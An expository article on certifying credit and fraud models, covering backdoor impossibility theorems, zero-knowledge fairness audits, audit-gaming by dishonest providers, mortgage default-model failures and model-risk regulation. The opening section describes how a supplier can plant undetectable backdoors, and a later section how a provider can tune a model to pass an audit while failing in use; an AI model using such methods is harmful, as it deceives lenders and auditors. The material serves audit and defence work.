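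A lender that buys a model may have no control over its training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) studies this case, using the example of a bank that outsources its loan model. A dishonest supplier could keep a secret key that shows how to reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

Their first theorem applies to any kind of model and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. It shows that a supplier can deliver a version with a backdoor, and that a tester who queries it without the key will not find, in any feasible amount of time, an input on which it differs from the honest version. A second theorem covers particular kinds of neural network and requires stronger cryptographic assumptions. For those networks, even an inspector who has all the weights and the training data can't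 tell whether there is a backdoor.

These results also imply that, for those kinds of network, no fast, sound verifier can certify more than a negligible share of decisions against changes as large as the backdoor needs. A sound verifier can't certify a decision that the key would reverse. If a fast one could certify many of the honest network's decisions, it would therefore distinguish that network from the backdoored one, which the second theorem rules out. This limit on verifiers is separate from Wurm's worst-case result that ruling out a backdoor is harder than proving robustness.

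However, if a sound verifier certifies a refusal, no secret key can overturn it within the certified set, whoever trained the model. A lender can therefore protect itself by buying only models that are easy to certify, such as large-spread tree ensembles or Lipschitz-bounded networks. The certificate should allow for rounding, because the supplier controls the weights and could choose them to exploit rounding errors. Exhaustive testing also works when an applicant can change only a few fields, because the theorems apply to sets of inputs too large to check one by one.

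Later work offers some defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. In 2024, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed how to remove backdoors by querying the model, if the true relationship between inputs and outcomes is close to a simple one, such as a linear formula. If the relationship is that simple, a lender might do better to fit the simple formula directly.

In 2024, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied whether defenders can recognise the suspicious input when it arrives. They proved that this is feasible for decision trees of moderate size if the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Under cryptographic assumptions, it isn't feasible for programs in general. That same year, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the impossibility results to a wider class of neural networks whose weights the supplier has deliberately made hard to interpret.

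### Proving a property of a secret model

Banks often don't want to show their models to outsiders, for commercial reasons and because a fraudster could use the details. Two cryptographic tools let outsiders check a model without the bank disclosing it.

The first tool is a commitment, a short code that the bank calculates from its model and a random number. The code reveals nothing about the model, but the bank can't later claim that the code came from a different model. The second tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the bank convince an auditor that a claim about the committed model is true without revealing anything else. To produce one, software rewrites the calculation behind the claim as a long list of simple equations. The bank then proves that it knows values that satisfy all the equations, without disclosing those values.

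After the audit, the bank has to prove that each decision came from the committed model. Otherwise it could pass the audit with one model and use another.

FairProof, which Chhavi Yadav and colleagues published in 2024, gives each customer a certificate of individual fairness. The certificate proves the model's decision and a lower limit on a measure of how fairly the model treats people similar to that customer. The bank must produce a new proof for every customer, and these proofs give no assurance about the model before it goes into use.

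FairZK, which Tianyu Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, certifies group fairness for much larger models. It proves an upper limit on the gap between groups, using a formula based on the model's weights and summary statistics of the data. It doesn't need to run the model on each record, so it could certify a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The approach works only for properties that have such a formula, and the proven limit can be higher than the true gap.

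ZK-SR117 (Uddin and colleagues, August 2026), named after US supervisory guidance on model risk, runs the model on the records inside the proof, so it can also check properties that depend on outcomes. Uddin and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression with four inputs, dividing 32,768 mortgage records into 32 batches and proving the number of approvals in each group for every batch. Each proof took less than four seconds to produce, and checking all 32 took less than two seconds. The approval gap calculated from the proofs was 6.24 percentage points, compared with 6.53 in all the records held back from training.

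The number of records matters here as much as the cryptography. In a simulation with a permitted gap of five points, an audit of 1,024 records flagged a model with a true gap of seven points only 12.8% of the time. An audit of 32,768 records flagged it 88.7% of the time.

A proof can also be valid when the result is poor. The same method produced equally valid proofs that this model had a calibration error of 33 percentage points.

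The main obstacle for lenders is that the proof software doesn't support boosted-tree models, and it rejected one with only ten trees. Uddin and colleagues would have to build the equations for each tree by hand. They also haven't yet implemented a separate commitment to the model's weights or the random selection of records that their design calls for.

The proof software also rounds the model's numbers when it converts them to fixed-point form, so the proof applies to the converted model. In the calibration test, the conversion changed the result by only 0.04 percentage points, but a decision close to the threshold could still differ. A bank could remove this difference by using the fixed-point version for its real decisions.

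### A model that passes the audit and fails in use

A proof that a model is accurate on an audit data set applies only to that data set. In July 2026, *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest provider that knew the audit data in advance could produce a model with over 99% accuracy in the audit and less than 30% on fresh data from the same population. The cryptography worked as intended, and the audited model was the one in use.

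Fairness audits failed in the same way. On three data sets, models showed almost no gap between the sexes in the audit, but in use the gap was close to its maximum. Partial knowledge of the audit data could be enough to produce this result. Standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data often failed to detect a problem, so auditors can't rely on them.

Luck and colleagues then examined nine earlier certification schemes and found six at least partly exposed. Three are exposed as published, unless the auditor can trust the provider to supply honest data. The other three don't specify when the provider sees the audit data, and would be exposed if the auditor used a public data set. FairProof isn't exposed, because it certifies each customer's decision directly and doesn't need an audit data set.

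### Audit data that the provider has not seen

The remedy is to make the audit data independent of the model and its training data. The order of the steps ensures this:

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random sample from the population.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge how the committed model performs on that sample.

Since the provider can't change the model after seeing the sample, ordinary statistics apply. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is t. The auditor passes the model if its error rate on n sampled cases is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin for chance. The probability of passing a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ is then at most

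2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases and δ = 2%, this probability is less than one in a thousand. If the limit is 10%, the auditor accepts up to 12% in the sample and can be confident that the true rate is at most 14%. With 40,000 cases, δ can be 1%, and the guaranteed limit falls to 12%. Luck and colleagues prove a similar result for gaps in approval rates. Both results assume that the population stays the same after the audit.

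An auditor should use each sample only once, because the provider usually sees it during the audit and could prepare its next model for it. Alternatively, the auditor could keep the sample hidden with further cryptography, which requires more computation, or audit continuously on customers' own applications. Fresh samples can't test claims about the training process, such as a promise that it protected customers' privacy.

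By this standard, the ZK-SR117 experiment doesn't give a guarantee about new applicants. Its records come from a public data set, and a fixed, published code determined which ones the proofs covered. The full design would make the selection unpredictable, but it would still draw from records the bank already holds. A random sample of those records can show how the model treats them, but a dishonest bank could have prepared the model for all of them.

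Independent data is especially hard to find in lending, because the lender usually holds the repayment records an auditor would want. An auditor could test the committed model on loans whose outcomes were still unknown when the lender made the commitment, but the audit would have to wait for repayment outcomes and would leave out rejected applicants. Approval rates don't depend on repayment, so an auditor can check them on applications that arrive in the weeks after the commitment.

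## Evidence from lenders' and payment firms' records

A proof can establish which model a bank used, but checking whether the model's predictions were right requires data on how the loans turned out. Some of the best-documented failures of default models come from the US mortgage market, where researchers can follow millions of loans from application to repayment or default. In the most closely studied case, lenders had changed how they chose borrowers, and nobody had attacked a model.

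### Subprime mortgages after lenders' incentives changed

A lender that securitises its mortgages sells them to investors, who then bear the losses if borrowers default. In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) studied how securitisation affected models that predict default. They used securitised US subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) issued between 1997 and 2006.

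Their argument depends on the difference between hard and soft information. An investor can verify hard information, such as a credit score. Soft information is what a loan officer learns but can't prove to an investor, such as signs that an applicant may soon lose his job. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and deposit, and 10 of them would default. After interviewing them all, a loan officer can identify eight of the 10. A lender that keeps its loans refuses those eight, so 2 of its 92 borrowers default, or 2.2%. If it sells the loans, investors pay a price based only on the score and deposit, so the interviews cost the lender money without raising the price. The lender stops interviewing and lends to all 100, and the default rate rises to 10% even though the borrowers' recorded scores and deposits are the same as before.

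Interest rates suggest that something like this happened. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2009), an earlier draft of the article, Rajan, Seru and Vig found that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the loan as a share of the property's value) explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Rates for borrowers with the same score also became more alike, especially at low scores, even after an adjustment for the growing standardisation of other loan terms.

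They then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitised fewer loans, and applied it to loans from 2001 onwards. The model predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as securitisation increased. The error was larger for borrowers with low credit scores, high loan-to-value ratios or little documentation, for whom soft information matters most.

As a check, Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to low-documentation loans from part of the early period and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000. The average error was close to zero. This supports their explanation, although they predicted only a few years ahead in this check, compared with up to six years in the main test.

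Falling house prices may explain part of the error, but the model also predicted too few defaults for loans issued between 2001 and 2004, when prices were rising. In a stricter test, the researchers kept updating the training period and added the change in state house prices over the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known when issuing it. About half of the error remained, which suggests that outdated training data and house prices account for the other half. The remaining error could come from the change in lending and anything else the model omitted.

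*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) describes a 2012 study by An and colleagues in which a model fitted to subprime loans from 2003 predicted about 40% too few defaults among loans from 2006. If 20% of the loans defaulted, for example, the model would have predicted 12%. The rating agency S&P made a correction of similar size in November 2007, when it raised its model's predicted defaults on no-documentation loans by about 60%.

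A proof of local robustness would have remained true throughout this period but would not have helped, because the chance of default for a given record had changed. Weighted conformal prediction can't correct such a concept shift either.

A shift certificate based on total variation could have covered the change if its limit had been large enough. A default rate of 20% instead of 12% means a total variation of at least 0.08, so a limit of 0.05 would have been too small. Even with a large enough limit, the certificate covers only the average across all loans. If the riskiest tenth of loans default at 40% instead of 20% and the rest perform as predicted, the total variation is 0.02, but an investor who bought only those loans would have twice the expected defaults.

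Rajan and colleagues connect the failure to the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that a statistical relationship can break down when a change in policy or incentives leads people to behave differently. Lenders had learned which variables investors looked at, and approved loans that scored well on them even when other information suggested a worse borrower. This strategic response came from lenders rather than applicants and didn't require altering any record, so a certificate that covered every lie an applicant could tell would not have covered it.

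### Default models after the crisis

Default models also failed after the market for privately securitised subprime loans had collapsed, so securitisation can't be the whole explanation. Kiefer and Mayock used records of millions of US mortgages issued between 2004 and 2016, including loans that lenders kept. They counted a loan as a default if, within 24 months, the borrower fell at least 90 days behind or went bankrupt, or the lender wrote off the loan or began foreclosure. They trained models on loans from some periods and tested them on loans from others.

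Logistic regression and machine-learning methods such as random forests could both be very inaccurate on loans from periods outside the training data. Kiefer and Mayock attribute this to changes in how borrowers' records relate to what happens later. Suppose a borrower owes $190,000 on a $200,000 home. If prices rise by 10%, she has $30,000 of equity and can sell the home if she loses her job. If they fall by 20%, she owes $30,000 more than the home is worth. Her application is the same in both cases, so a model trained on loans from a boom will underestimate her risk before a crash.

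This account is compatible with the earlier study, because lenders' incentives and house prices can both change the meaning of a record, and the subprime data contain both effects. But the account weakens the case for treating the subprime crisis as a one-off that a lender can avoid by keeping its loans.

Training on loans from a mixture of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but had little effect on the random forest's stability. A lender that switches to a more flexible model therefore can't assume that training on a longer loan history will make the new model more stable.

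A lender that monitors only how well its model ranks borrowers can miss this kind of failure. Suppose the model predicts default rates of 4% for one group and 8% for another, and the actual rates are 5% and 16%. The model still ranks the groups correctly, so its AUC could stay steady while the lender loses money on the second group. The lender needs a certificate that bounds the calibration error in each group separately.

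### False figures in mortgage applications

Misreporting is harder to measure than default because lenders rarely learn which applicants lied. In *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, Garmaise (2015) looked for signs of it in the assets that mortgage borrowers reported. If everyone were honest, about as many borrowers would report assets slightly above a round number, such as $100,000, as slightly below it. Garmaise found significantly more borrowers just above such thresholds, which suggests that some had inflated their figures.

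Borrowers who reported assets above the threshold were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments. The average delinquency rate was 20%. Among borrowers with unverified assets, the increase was more than 40 points. Misreporting was most common in areas with low financial literacy or social capital.

The method can't identify individual liars, since some people really do have slightly more than $100,000. But the size of the gap suggests that misreporting was common among borrowers just above a threshold. If honest borrowers fell behind at the average rate of 20%, misreporters would have to make up nearly a third of this group, even if every misreporter fell behind.

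The gap also doesn't mean that a small exaggeration causes missed payments. An applicant with $99,000 who reports $100,000 is only $1,000 poorer than she claims, but her willingness to lie may indicate problems that don't appear in her record. A local robustness certificate that allowed for assets overstated by 5% would guarantee that she'd have been approved with her true assets, but the lender would still have lent to someone much more likely to fall behind than an honest applicant with the same assets.

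Some certificates would prevent a lender from using this warning sign in its model. The model would have to rate someone who claims $100,000 in assets as riskier than someone who claims $99,000. That violates monotonicity in assets, and it makes the score change sharply over a small range, which a robustness certificate is meant to rule out. The lender could instead leave the score unchanged and send such applications for verification. Either approach would stop working once applicants learned to avoid round numbers and claim, for example, $101,300.

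Applicants may also choose the loan that makes lying easiest. *Credit Rationing, Income Exaggeration, and Adverse Selection in the Mortgage Market* examines "low-doc" mortgages made before the Great Recession, which required little proof of income. Most of these loans' additional risk came from borrowers who could have verified their income but chose not to, and these borrowers were more likely to exaggerate it. The perturbation set for such a lender should therefore include simultaneous changes to loan type and stated income, since a certificate that holds loan type fixed would not cover them.

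Some false figures came from the firms that sold mortgages to investors rather than from borrowers. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found that these firms gave false information about the borrower's housing equity for 7% to 14% of loans. These loans defaulted 70% more often than similar loans. The false information probably entered late in the chain of sales, so the original lender may have had the correct figure while the investor's model received the wrong one.

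A certificate for the investor's model would have covered these errors only if its perturbation set included them. A set built around dishonest applicants might well have held housing equity fixed, on the assumption that nobody other than the applicant would falsify it. But this kind of misrepresentation can explain only part of the subprime failure. If 14% of loans default 70% more often than expected, total defaults are about 10% higher than expected. If a model predicts 40% too few defaults, actual defaults are 67% higher than predicted. The two figures come from different sets of loans, so the comparison is rough.

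### Bank models during Covid-19

The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models used by UK banks?* (2021) reports on an August 2020 survey of 26 banks, which together held around 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of them, or about nine banks, said Covid had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models.

In *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) attribute the decline to large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers postpone payments. Banks had to recalibrate their traditional models as well. Bholat and colleagues report that the crisis changed both the data entering the models and the relationships the models had learned. The second change is concept shift, so reweighting alone could not have repaired the models.

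The survey measured the fall in performance only by asking whether the effect was small or large. It also came too early to show how well credit models predicted defaults in the pandemic. Loans issued since March 2020 were at most a few months old, and postponed payments could hide borrowers who were in trouble. Some banks that reported no harm may not have known about it yet.

Government support also changed how some loans were made. The state fully guaranteed Bounce Back Loans, and businesses applied for them without any assessment of their creditworthiness. As with securitisation, someone other than the lender bore the loss. A model trained on ordinary business loans has learned from borrowers a bank had screened, so its predictions may be too optimistic for unscreened borrowers.

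A bank that based a shift certificate's limit on the previous few years of data would probably have set it too low for the pandemic. Deng's rule for approving payments automatically would have had the same weakness if the firm had chosen its maximum monthly rise in fraud during a calm period.

### How UK firms check their models

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, surveyed the industry about AI again in 2026. Legal 500 reports that 196 firms responded and that most of the detailed results come from 105 of them. Participation was voluntary (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*). The results cover all kinds of AI, so they are only a rough guide to how firms handle credit and fraud models.

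According to Lewis Silkin, human approval, pre-deployment review and vendor checks were widespread among firms, but ongoing monitoring and periodic review were significantly less common. The mortgage failures suggest that this is the wrong balance, because a pre-deployment test on loans from 1999 and 2000 would have found an average error near zero, and the failures began with the loans that followed.

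According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA observed in October 2026 that some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI. Others had deployed tools before they had clear governance, so staff had no clear way to escalate problems.

Dependence on vendors makes certification harder. Third-party systems made up 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. Unless the vendor hands over the model, the firm has to use randomised smoothing or another method that needs only the model's outputs, or trust the vendor's own certificate.

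None of these controls proves a property of a model, but the survey results don't show whether any bank, insurer or payment firm formally verifies a learned model. A lender that trains boosted trees with monotonic constraints already has a global guarantee, but it may regard this as an ordinary training setting and never report it as verification. Published research doesn't answer the question either. The tests of CERBO on rejected applicants and of ZK-SR117 on mortgage applications used existing data sets, so they show that the methods can run on financial records, but not that a lender uses them for live decisions.

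The survey is also a poor guide to attacks on models. Lewis Silkin reports that 80% of respondents expect the cyber capabilities of advanced AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. That forecast covers cyber risk in general and doesn't measure how often anyone has altered an application or a payment to deceive a model.

### What the records leave out

A fraud that nobody notices appears in a payment firm's records as a legitimate payment. Suppose thieves make 1,000 fraudulent payments. The firm eventually confirms 800 of them as fraud, and its model had flagged 760 of those 800. The model appears to catch 95% of fraud, but if it flagged none of the other 200 payments, it caught only 76%.

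The missing cases are also likely to include the most successful evasions, and a conformal threshold calibrated on confirmed frauds gives no guarantee against those. Mortgage researchers have an advantage because a missed payment appears in the records whether or not anyone discovers the lie behind it. But Garmaise's method depends on borrowers favouring round numbers, so it would not detect someone who overstates $60,000 as $97,400.

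A bank that discovers a way to fool its fraud model also has reason to fix the problem quietly, since publishing the details would help fraudsters. It can't hide the performance of securitised mortgages, because investors and researchers can see the defaults. The published evidence is therefore much better on distribution shift than on evasion, and would be even if evasion cost firms more.

The publicly known cases of evasion may also be unusual. The fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender took $30,000 in a single day. If he had taken a few hundred dollars a month, the lender might have recorded the losses as ordinary defaults.

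## What supervisors and laws ask for

In April 2011, after a financial crisis in which many models underestimated losses, US bank supervisors published guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. They asked developers to show that a model was robust and stable, and to check that small changes in its inputs did not cause unexpectedly large changes in its output.

This is close to an informal version of local robustness, but a bank could satisfy it by trying a few values. In the earlier three-tree model, a pay rise past £44,000 lowers an applicant's score. A validator who raised every test applicant's income by 1% would notice this only if someone in the sample earned between about £43,600 and £44,000. A verifier would find the drop even if the sample had no such applicant.

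### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The guidance covers boosted trees and neural networks that score applicants or payments. It excludes simple rules that don't use such theories, generative AI, and agentic AI (systems that can take actions themselves). If a bank uses a language model to read payslips and a boosted-tree model to score applicants, the guidance applies only to the scoring model.

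The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models.

None of this guidance is binding. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were nonetheless asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and identity checks.

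SR 26-2 describes three parts of validation. A review of conceptual soundness examines the model's design, assumptions and data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start earlier if it limits the model's use or watches the model more closely.

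The new text is much shorter than the old one and omits some of the passages most relevant to certificates, including the request to show that a model is robust and stable. Orrick notes that the agencies also dropped the discussion of verifying a model's computer code, which addressed the gap between a model on paper and the software that makes decisions.

The same principles apply to vendor models, even if the vendor withholds its code, data or methods. The agencies call it sound practice for a bank to understand the model's design and development data, and to keep comparing its predictions with outcomes. A separate proposal to replace the 2023 guidance on third parties would let banks accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or there are few alternatives, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. A bank whose vendor refused to supply a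 certificate could probably justify going without one on those grounds.

### The promised request for information

In April, the agencies also promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about model risk and banks' use of AI (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The request was still only planned on 9 July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and it does not appear to have come out by mid-November. The FDIC has published its own request, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes it as a consultation on IT examinations.

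The OCC has partly filled the gap for generative and agentic systems. On 4 November it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that takes its title from the US government's new term for AI. A footnote keeps other AI models under the April guidance. The framework creates no new requirements, but it suggests what examiners may look for. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists monitoring of both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validation at a single point in time may not be enough for a system that changes through updates or new prompts; a robustness certificate has the same limitation.

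### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act is binding, but its list of high-risk systems includes few kinds of financial models. Annex III lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not list systems for motor or home insurance, or credit models that assess companies. The Act's preamble justifies the rule for credit scoring on the grounds that scoring affects people's access to money, housing and other essential services, and that it may discriminate.

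Under the European Commission's guidelines, a system is exempt from the high-risk category if its main purpose is to detect financial fraud, according to *High risk AI in financial services*, an article by the law firm William Fry on Mondaq. Models for detecting money laundering are normally outside the category too, unless they are also used to assess creditworthiness. William Fry adds that a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if one of its functions is. The credit rules would therefore probably apply to a single score sold for both fraud and credit, unless fraud detection is clearly its main purpose.

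Because of the exemption, the Act requires protection against deliberately misleading inputs for credit models but not for fraud models, even though fraud models face the most determined attackers. Card issuers often bear fraud losses, so they have their own reason to protect these models.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity under Article 15

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. In the instructions for use, the provider, meaning the firm that develops the system or has it developed, must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If it keeps learning after release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs to later decisions.

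The cybersecurity duty covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to change how a system behaves by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against altered training data and inputs designed to make the model fail. The duty more clearly covers a fraudster who searches for a combination of answers that the model handles badly than an applicant who overstates her income. It isn't obvious that it covers the applicant, because the same lie could deceive a human loan officer.

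Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy, and it doesn't specify which input perturbations a model must withstand or what share of its predictions must be certified. For credit scoring, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. A lender that builds its own model therefore decides what levels of accuracy and robustness are appropriate and whether the model meets them, although a supervisor can later disagree.

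The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. It also lets some systems meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. This may help vendors of scoring software, but it doesn't replace the duties on accuracy and robustness.

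Another amendment affects fairness certificates. To test whether approval rates differ by ethnic origin, a lender needs data on applicants' origins, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. The amended Act lets providers and the firms that use high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

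### Standards for robustness

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duty. These standards are late, and the preamble to the Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) gives the delay as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. Without a standard on robustness, each lender has to choose its own tests and defend them.

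The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys ways to assess it, and Part 2 (2023) sets out how to use formal methods to prove properties such as the stability of a decision over a set of inputs. A lender could use Part 2 to document which property it proved and over which inputs.

The series is voluntary and does not set a minimum level of robustness for credit models. It covers only neural networks, so it leaves out boosted trees, the models for which exact verification has worked best on credit data. Following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as following a harmonised standard would.

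### The UK and Singapore

Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks' financial soundness, has applied its model risk principles, SS1/23, to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. Unlike SR 26-2, SS1/23 still includes an explicit expectation that banks verify that a model's implementation works as intended. A bank could meet part of this expectation by running the deployed system on every permitted version of a record, or by using a certificate that accounts for rounding.

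In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. The proposal covers generative AI and AI agents, which SR 26-2 leaves out. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. The more important systems would need stronger controls in areas such as fairness, testing and monitoring. As in the UK, firms would choose their own methods.

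### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have a more specific duty to individual applicants. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. However complicated the model is, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually used, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

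A verifier can prove that certain facts are sufficient for a refusal. Under the two-question lending rule, anyone with ten or fewer years as a customer and more than five recent applications is refused, whatever else is in the record. This proof supports giving both facts as reasons, but it doesn't establish which is the principal reason. In a model with hundreds of trees, even the smallest sufficient set of facts may be too large to help the applicant.

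Monotonicity can prevent absurd reasons for credit decisions. Chen and Ye's unconstrained model rated some very late payers as safer than people who were less late, so a lender explaining its decision accurately might have to tell an applicant that her payment was not late enough. A monotonic model can't produce that reason, though its other reasons may still be hard to explain.

### Matching certificates to requirements

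None of these texts requires a formal proof. A certificate can still serve as evidence for part of most requirements, as the table shows.

| Requirement | Possible evidence | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness (SR 26-2) | Proof of monotonicity | Which columns should be monotonic |
| Outcomes analysis (SR 26-2) | Confidence limits on errors, from fresh loans | Acceptable error, and how to treat rejected applicants |
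| Ongoing monitoring (SR 26-2) | Shift certificate or conformal prediction | How large a shift is plausible |
| Vendor models (SR 26-2) | Randomised smoothing or a zero-knowledge proof | Whether the vendor's chosen property matters to the bank |
| Stated accuracy (Article 15) | Confidence limits for each class | Which measure to state, and what level is appropriate |
| Resilience to errors (Article 15) | Local robustness proof that allows for blanks and rounding | Which errors are realistic |
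| Misleading inputs (Article 15) | Proof over feasible changes within a budget | What attackers can change, and at what cost |
| Altered training data (Article 15) | Vote among sub-models trained on separate data | How many bad records to expect |
| Bias in data and decisions (AI Act) | Individual or group fairness certificate | Which fairness criterion to use |
| Reasons for refusal (Regulation B) | Proof that the stated facts are sufficient | Which reasons are the principal ones |

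The evidence for stated accuracy is the easiest to produce. Suppose a lender tests its finished model on a fresh random sample of 1,000 borrowers who defaulted, and the model flags 760 of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the lender can be 95% confident that the model would flag at least 72.1% of similar defaulters. Stating 72.1% with its confidence level would be more informative than stating 76% alone, but that bound would not cover rejected applicants or defaulters in a recession.

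The monitoring requirement is the hardest to meet with a proof, because no certificate can replace the outcomes the bank has to wait for.

### The case for asking for certificates

SR 26-2 retains "effective challenge", which means that independent experts examine a model critically and have enough influence to change it. With a certificate, those experts can rerun the verifier, question the perturbation set and ask why some decisions failed.

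Producing a certificate can also take modest effort, for instance when only a few fields can change or when a boosted-tree model has monotonic constraints. A supervisor could request certificates only for models with a large effect on customers or on the bank's finances. That would fit SR 26-2, which ties the rigour of testing to a model's importance.

Certificates may be most useful for vendor models. Many banks can't inspect the models they buy, and the surveys of UK firms show that they rely heavily on vendors' assurances. A vendor could prove a property once and give the proof to every customer, but each bank would still have to check that the proof covered its own threshold and data preparation.

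### The case that certificates would create false assurance

If a rule set only a minimum certified share, vendors could easily meet it by certifying against small errors. Suppose one vendor certifies 98% of its decisions against income errors of £100, and another certifies 80% against errors of £5,000. Under a 90% minimum, the first vendor would pass and the second would fail, even though it had proved stability against far larger errors. The rule would also have to specify the perturbation set, and one set is unlikely to suit mortgages, credit cards and insurance.

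Certificates could also draw attention away from failures such as the subprime mortgage losses, which a proof of local robustness would not have prevented. UK firms already check models more before deployment than afterwards, and a certificate would be another check before deployment. If it took staff or money from monitoring deployed models, it could leave a lender worse protected.

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* similarly objects that AI committees and policies can appear to deal with a risk that remains. A certificate may be more persuasive than a policy because it contains a mathematical proof, and a board member may not notice that the proof covers only £100. A dishonest provider could even prepare its model for the audit data.

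These objections are strongest against a pass mark or a general label such as "certified robust", and weaker against a supervisor who asks for a specific property and reads its conditions. For example, the supervisor could ask what share of approvals would still stand if applicants had overstated their income by 10%, with separate results for borrowers who later defaulted. The lender would have to name the model version and the fields it held fixed, and report the decisions it could not certify. The supervisor would need examiners who understand the answer, and the exercise would be a poor use of time at a small bank whose loan officers verify every income by hand.
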